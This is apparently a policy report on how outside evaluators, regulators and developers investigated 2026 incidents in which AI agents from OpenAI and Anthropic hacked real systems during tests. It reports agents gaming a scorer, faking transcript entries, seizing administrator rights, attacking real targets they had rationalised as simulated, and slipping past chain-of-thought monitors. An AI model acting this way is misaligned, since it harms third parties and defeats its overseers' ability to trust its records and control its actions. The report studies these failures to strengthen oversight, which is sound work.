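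Disclosure also matters to the people who use a model. A real problem is six times as likely once an audit escalates, and a hospital or a power company might want to know that before it connects the model to its systems. How strong their claim to know is depends on whether the model is already in use. If the developer hasn't released it or used it internally, keeping a thirty-day deep audit secret exposes few people to extra risk and protects the reputation of a developer that turns out to be clean. If customers already depend on the model, each week of secrecy exposes them to a risk that the auditors know about. By default, the authorizer could keep audits of unreleased models confidential until they end, and audits of models in use confidential for a much shorter time. It should also be able to warn the public at any time if the evidence becomes serious, because even an unreleased model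 can do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

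## What happened when AI incidents led to outside investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to outside investigations in 2026 after their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began their own inquiries. These cases can be used to check two claims about when outsiders currently get deep access. The first is that they get it only after a real incident, not just a strange test score. The second is that the company under examination decides whether to grant it, unless a government is asking.

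### Six days at OpenAI

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July it added that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. It had already asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents did inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

The agreement with METR came one day after METR published its proposal for such investigations. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.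 The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team questioned how OpenAI had selected them, and OpenAI invited it back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

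METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after the extra visits. Until the third visit, the team thought a word the agents kept using referred to a phase of one of their projects. It turned out to be the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

Even six days is far less than the weeks or months METR had expected a full investigation to take. To read every transcript in that time, three people would each have had to read more than 70 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR expects that they made errors it hasn't caught. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free model use. That alone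 falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level.

The team could not run the model that had mainly driven the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it stopped the investigators from trying to reproduce the behaviour, a step METR's proposal had treated as necessary. A deep audit tier would need a safe way to run quarantined models.

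The records were vulnerable to tampering. Some agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found faked entries, all small and obvious experiments, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents but can't rule it out. A rule that makes developers preserve logs as soon as a trigger fires should therefore also require them to keep the logs where the model can't reach them.

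OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could state whether it thought anything important was missing. METR stated that nothing important was missing, except where the text noted it. METR also admits that it worried other companies might avoid inviting investigators if the report went badly for OpenAI, and that this affected its decisions on wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

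### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's work had informed OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so it is hard to know what the company would have written alone. METR mainly added the scale of the attack and the motive for it to what the public had already heard. About 700 agents took part, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). METR also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked, which corrects the simpler story that they were after the answers.

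OpenAI's report covers matters that METR did not examine. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm it. A regulator would probably most want to know whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner, and only OpenAI has so far given a detailed account of that.

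### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic first did its own search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the first search had missed. Preparing for outside scrutiny thus uncovered an incident before METR had published anything.

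Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 percent) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. A regulator might run a similar tiered search inside a company. The weakness of Anthropic's search is that Claude belongs to the same family of models as the ones being investigated.

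In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Someone had wrongly left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September, after its researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and examined their internal activity. In the incident involving Mythos 5, stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to the models' habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regrets relying so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

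The July explanation would have made the incident look like a false alarm to an authorizer, because it was plausible, pointed to a fault in the test software, and came from the people who knew the system best. A scheme that let a developer's first explanation close a case would have closed this one about six weeks before the developer changed its mind.

Anthropic's routine checks had given no warning that its models could misbehave this badly. Its pre-release audit had caught all three planted saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, but nobody had thought to test the models on a hacking exercise that had no proper solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. The live monitors,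 which block dangerous actions, reliably caught such behaviour. A trigger that relies on a model's reasoning can therefore fail even if the model isn't trying to fool it.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release audit. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is unsure how well the result predicts their real-world behavior.

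METR's investigation at Anthropic has wider terms than its investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees give METR confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic announced the agreement in an analysis that press reports date to 9 September, and eight weeks from then would have ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR had listed no report on these incidents among its publications. METR published its OpenAI report four weeks after its agreement with OpenAI, but that investigation had far narrower questions.

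Another incident provides some independent evidence. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the analyses that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. The institute found that the model kept attacking even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing, which fits Anthropic's revised diagnosis. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The institute could investigate without waiting for a developer's permission because it had run the test itself.

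### A deep review that no incident prompted

METR had already examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally that spring, in a pilot that no incident had prompted. Each company received a private report and approved which of its confidential facts METR could publish. None could veto the public report, and METR describes this lack of a veto as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

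Each company could also leave the pilot without anyone hearing about it, until it approved the use of its confidential information. The report names the four companies that stayed, and readers can't tell whether others joined and left. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

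METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet make such deployments hard to shut down. METR published its findings in May, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agents began to coordinate on their message board. The review, which no incident had triggered, did not predict the attack, but it identified the kind of danger that the companies' routine tests later failed to catch.

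The pilot also shows the limits of periodic review. METR's assessment ended on 16 March, and OpenAI dates the behaviour behind the attack to May, so even a perfect review in March could not have found it. METR tentatively plans a second round for late 2026, which would leave at least seven months between rounds. Companies that change their training every few weeks would need a way to start a review sooner, in addition to scheduled reviews.

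METR has also done in-depth reviews that were not prompted by an incident. In an exercise published in March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood, followed in October. These reviews let outsiders closely examine a company's defences against its own agents, which fixed tests of a model do not cover.

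### What the European Commission has asked for

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. A missing document is an easy trigger to apply because nobody has to judge how suspicious a company looks.

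It is less clear what prompted the questions on security. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, links them to the attacks by the two companies' agents and reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Office had first asked the largest companies what safeguards and outside testing they had in place. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only in early November.

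If Virkkunen's account is complete, this is the closest any of the 2026 cases came to a tiered process. The Office put general questions to several companies, then more searching ones to two of them because of what their models had done. But in the second round it only asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing, which fits Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth incident.

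OpenAI and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, in which officials would examine a model themselves.

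Four months after it gained its powers, the Office is known to have received only written answers. METR signed its agreement and had a team on OpenAI's premises that evening. The difference is partly because a legal request needs a stated purpose and a deadline, and a company at risk of a large fine will have lawyers check every sentence. OpenAI also had more to gain from helping METR, because METR had no power to punish it.

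The companies may also contest whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far it reaches, and the Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale. However, Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do this. Whether the Act applies matters for any European deep tier because all the incidents described here happened during tests, and a law that covered only released products would leave out the stage at which these models did damage.

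### The Federal Trade Commission

The American inquiry has given outsiders even less to assess. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies over the recent safety incidents. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence), according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

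The FTC has published no results. It can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually looks at whether a business has deceived or harmed consumers. It could decide that a company misdescribed its safety measures without finding out why a model behaved as it did, so its findings may not replace a technical investigation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was committed to working with independent assessors and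 was completing contracts with several.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that welcomes evaluators might still dismiss someone for giving them material outside the agreed channels, but a company might also use a confidentiality policy to punish an employee for being too frank. Either way, the remaining staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved evaluators, and some may now say less. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in August and found them forthcoming, but an investigator who arrived after October might find researchers less open.

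Fear among staff matters more in deep audits than in routine ones, because it can undermine interviews but not fixed tests. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem by permitting employees to share confidential information. A stronger agreement would let staff speak to investigators without their managers knowing who had talked, and would have the authorizer review any dismissal that followed.

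### Whether it takes an incident, and who decides

| Examination | What prompted it | Who authorized it | What outsiders saw | Time | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers; not the main model | Six days on site | Report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Four break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Transcripts from a wide period; staff | Eight weeks, extendable | No report by 23 November |
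| METR's pilot | No incident | Each of the four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning; confidential information | One month | Report that no company could veto |
| UK institute | Attack during its own test | Nobody else needed to | Records of its own test | July to October | Analysis on 23 October |
| EU AI Office | New powers, then the incidents | The Commission | Written replies | Since 29 August | No findings |
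| FTC | Unclear; the subpoenas concern incidents | The FTC | Documents it demanded | Since September or earlier | No findings |

Deep access does not always require a real incident. Incidents prompted the investigations of particular events at OpenAI and Anthropic, but METR's pilot and its work on Anthropic's monitoring began by agreement. The record includes no deep examination that began with an odd test score. In the closest case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model that too often mentioned being tested, and no deeper examination followed.

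One explanation is that a test score would not have shown these problems. At OpenAI, many of the agents had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR's understanding is that an agent could have passed by submitting an answer it had worked out illegitimately. The evidence of misconduct was in the transcripts and on other people's computers, so a routine tier should have a person or program review what the model did as well as whether it succeeded.

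Another explanation is that publicity changes a company's incentives. Once OpenAI had disclosed the attack, inviting investigators could do little further harm to its reputation and might repair some of it. A company that alone knows about a strange score has the opposite incentive, because inviting investigators would reveal that something was wrong. If this is right, voluntary investigations will keep following scandals, and only a compulsory trigger will start one before the damage occurs.

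The claim that the company decides is better supported. In every examination by a private group, the developer gave permission and could have refused. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Even so, METR got more data at OpenAI by pointing out what was missing. OpenAI knew that METR would publish a description of the gaps, and may have preferred to supply the transcripts. An auditor that can publish the limits on its access has some leverage, but only over companies that care what the report says.

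### What a few voluntary cases cannot show

Both companies that faced such an investigation consented to it, but two cases are too few to rule out a true consent rate as low as 16 percent. That figure assumes the two are typical of the industry, but both had already admitted what happened and had publicly supported outside evaluation. The cases don't show how a developer would respond if it denied the incident, or if the break-in had harmed nobody who could complain.

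The investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic also don't help to decide what should trigger outside access. The incidents were real, so they can't be used to estimate how many alarms would be false. Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. A regulator would need investigations of minor and doubtful events, including some that turned out to be harmless, to learn how serious an event should be before outsiders come in.

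All three private examinations in the table also depended on METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its practices, such as refusing payment and protecting its relationships with developers, may explain some of what looks like a general pattern. Another evaluator might have received less access, or published more and never been invited back. Capacity is a problem too, because two incidents in one summer were enough to occupy the same small group at both companies. If four developers had needed a deep audit in the same month, there might well have been too few people able to do the work.

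## Trials of secure access and the terms developers accept

Developers that let outsiders in during 2026 limited what they could read, copy and publish. The limits respond to five main fears.

| Fear | Usual safeguards | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Tools that run on the developer's servers; limits on outgoing data; secure enclaves | Sound in principle; the one enclave pilot described below used small systems |
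| Leaked training methods | Access limited to what the task needs; redactions | Redactions work, but they also remove evidence |
| Knowledge carried to a rival | Clean teams; cooling-off periods; bans on working for two developers at once | Familiar from other industries; no published trial in AI |
| Misuse of models without safeguards | Vetted staff; accounts that expire; hardware keys | One known theft of an evaluator's key, which opened only public models |
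| Legal exposure | Withholding lawyers' advice; confidentiality clauses | Ordinary legal practice, but it can hide relevant facts |

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) discuss most of these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

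Most of the real examples developers cite did not involve audits. For instance, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI infrastructure, but he was an insider. The closest case to an audit came in 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The fear of theft is therefore reasonable, but there is little public evidence that hired evaluators have caused such harm.

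### Tools that run where the model is

Meta's researchers received copies of the model, but an auditor doesn't need a copy. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor's programs run on the developer's server, which returns only the results.

The server can also limit how much data leaves each day. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 2,000 gigabytes of weights. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to copy them. The same limit would let an auditor export more than 100 million words of transcripts a day, far more than a team could read. It would hinder only auditors who wanted to export activations. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, a gigabyte holds that layer's activations for about 50,000 tokens. Auditors can avoid the limit by analyzing the activations on the server.

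A limit on outgoing data can protect weights because they are huge, but it doesn't protect training methods. A description of a clever method may fit on one page, and an auditor can simply remember it. Technical safeguards therefore protect weights well but methods poorly, so keeping methods secret depends mostly on the conduct of the people involved.

### How an enclave protects both sides

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret test questions and a developer has a secret model:

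1. Both sides read and approve a program that puts the questions to the model and reports the score.
2. The enclave loads the program and sends each side a signed fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone had altered a line.
3. If the fingerprint matches, the developer sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the key that unlocks its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs, releases the score and erases everything else.

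The auditor never holds the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. A fingerprint of the weights could also confirm that the auditor tested the version the developer later released. The model could still recognise that the questions are a test.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a pilot of secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. So far it has covered only small, non-production systems. A small model can fit on one chip, but a frontier model runs across many, so the enclave must also protect the connections between them. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a developer and a government tester can agree on a procedure than that the procedure would work on the models that most need auditing. Enclaves can also be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like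 a machine's timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues list these attacks among the risks of access to the computers that run a model.

Enclaves suit routine audits better than deep ones. A routine test is fixed in advance, so both sides can approve the program once and reuse it. In a deep audit, the auditor often decides what to do next after seeing a strange result, and would need approval for each new program. An enclave that released only scores would also have hidden most of what METR learned at OpenAI, because the evidence was in the transcripts.

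### Passwords, escorts and rivals

Even honest evaluators can be a weak point in security. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole an API key for publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR noticed attackers systematically probing its public-facing systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR investigated with security consultants and believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

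The March theft did little harm because the stolen key did not give access to an unreleased model without safeguards, which the thieves could have used to plan attacks. The theft is a reason to use two of the simplest precautions, narrow access and automatic expiry, which Hurel and colleagues also recommend.

A developer can avoid depending on the auditors' security by making them use its own machines on its premises. The developer can then record every file the auditors open and every command they run. These logs help to trace a leak, but a dishonest developer could also use them to work out what the auditors suspect and prepare its answers. An outside custodian could hold the logs and open them only if somebody reported a leak.

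Escorts raise a similar problem. Reuters reported in October, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that AI companies were discussing whether their employees should observe embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee. An observer does little harm to the audit while auditors study weights, but could stop an engineer from admitting a mistake in an interview, particularly at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

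The companies were also considering a rule that evaluators embedded at one developer couldn't work at another at the same time. A stricter version would add a cooling-off period. If six developers each hosted a team of six, and evaluators had to wait twelve months after each four-month stay before joining another developer, each person could be embedded for only four months in every sixteen. Filling the 36 places would take 144 people, far more than METR employs. Evaluators could stay longer at each company, but they might become too friendly with their hosts.

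A ban would also remove some of the knowledge that makes evaluators useful. Someone who has seen four companies' monitoring systems can tell whether a fifth company's is unusually weak. Clean teams are a possible compromise. Before a merger, a clean team sees both companies' secrets and passes on only approved summaries. An evaluator could likewise let one group see a developer's training methods and share only the conclusions with colleagues who work with the developer's rivals. Like a cooling-off period, this relies on people keeping promises that are hard to check.

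### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, as CNA reported:

| Tier | Evaluator named so far | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
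| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

These tiers rank evaluators by how far Anthropic trusts them. Anthropic says new evaluators need its approval to publish while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after SecureBio finishes reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator can thus move up by doing good work, but an alarming result about a model doesn't automatically give the evaluator more access.

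A first-tier evaluator might be the first to find something alarming, but it would need the company's permission to tell the public. Anthropic could fix this by letting every evaluator report a trigger to an authorizer, even if the evaluator had to wait before publishing. The authorizer could then bring in METR or another evaluator that already had deeper access.

METR's team has Anthropic laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for a public authority, METR is there at the company's invitation.

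According to CNA, customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits to METR. UA.News instead says that Anthropic may remove this information from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR could take unpublished information into account only if it had seen it.

If METR can't see these categories at all, each exclusion limits its audit. Conversations with customers are some of the best evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, though records of Anthropic's own use of its models are a partial substitute. A white-box auditor who doesn't know a model's architecture may struggle to interpret its activations. Withholding legal advice is easier to defend, since showing it to an outsider can end its protection in court. But a company could also hide awkward safety discussions by routing them through its lawyers. Contracts could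 prevent this by stating that test results and incident records don't become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Unnamed sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

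Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a contract could define nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees as confidential, so that definition may matter more than a promise of independence.

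On 14 October, METR proposed terms for working with developers. Developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic's announcement the next day met at least some of these terms, giving up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices and accepting that METR could question redactions in public.

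OpenAI announced its agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
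- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can test copies of the model saved during training.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

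Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The limits on what Apollo can publish under its agreement may matter even more. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may disclose the lack of confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

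In the imagined audit, an engineer's interview explained the low hacking score. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor would have had to find the same fact in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This rule prevents auditors from publishing one employee's misunderstanding as fact, but it makes interviews less useful when the company disagrees with its own staff. The terms could instead let the auditor publish the statement as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply.

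### The evidence missing from METR's November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test of these terms so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D), because a rapid acceleration could bring dangerous abilities before anyone was ready for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and spent over eleven weeks on the work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with about 18 on site for the three investigators at OpenAI. The project began well before Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, and Anthropic treats the two as separate.

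METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

In the published benchmark results, Anthropic's own models appeared to be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Because METR could discuss this openly, it offered two possible explanations, and readers can judge which is more convincing. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, so readers can't assess it.

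Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

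METR replied, in effect, that the public has to trust its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to fit it together. Readers can't compare this evidence with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own view, according to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also struggled to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed, but it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

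Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the broader argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies' claims about loss of control, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because readers know the accounting rules behind it. AI evaluators don't have such rules yet, so other researchers need the evidence to develop them.

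Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since an account of how to speed up AI research could plausibly do harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic alone decides what to redact. An authorizer could rule on disputed redactions, or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could check the removed evidence and report whether it agreed. Redactions could also expire after a year or so, when the methods would be less useful to a rival.

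A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some reason for optimism about the right to publish conclusions. METR compared a public document with the private version that Anthropic shared. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

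Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. In that version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two, which matters in any scheme where crossing a threshold triggers deeper access.

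METR begins such reports with a statement about redactions, which lets readers compare the reports. In the pilot with four companies, METR said no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. A regulator could easily require the same statement from every evaluator.

### Whether safeguards should tighten as access deepens

It seems natural to have light safeguards for black-box access and strict ones for white-box access. Hurel and colleagues' ratings support this only in part. They rate a risk as high if a type of access is a primary means of causing the harm. The table shows some of their ratings, which they describe as indicative:

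| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying its development methods | Tampering with the model | Getting around its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
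| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

Changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries are among the least risky. But queries are rated higher than reading internals for the risk that someone gets around a model's safeguards. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long are a risk for several kinds of access, so Hurel and colleagues want strict control of accounts for every evaluation. METR's stolen key, for example, gave only the shallowest kind of access. An auditor with an ordinary API key may also work from anywhere, whereas a white-box auditor is more likely to use the developer's own equipment.

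The extra safeguards should therefore match the type of access. Auditors should read weights only on machines that can't export them. Training records need careful limits on who may read them. Fine-tuning should be done on a disposable copy of the model, so that an auditor's changes can't reach customers. Hurel and colleagues rate tampering a high risk when outsiders can change a model, but their table of safeguards has no separate row for it.

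The paper also mostly leaves out harm that starts with the model itself. It was published in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Deep audits often use models with their safeguards removed, so containing the model matters at least as much as protecting the company's secrets. METR said in August that a first scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Safeguards against this kind of harm clearly should tighten as access deepens, and they would also make it safer for a developer to let investigators run a quarantined model.

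### Which safeguards weaken the audit

Disposable copies, expiring accounts and limits on outgoing data barely hinder auditors, because they don't restrict what an auditor can look at. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting auditors to what they need for a stated purpose. This works well for a routine test, where everyone knows the purpose, but it is harder to apply in a deep audit, where the auditor may not know what is relevant until they find it. The authorizer could set a boundary, such as three months of training records, and let auditors read freely inside it.

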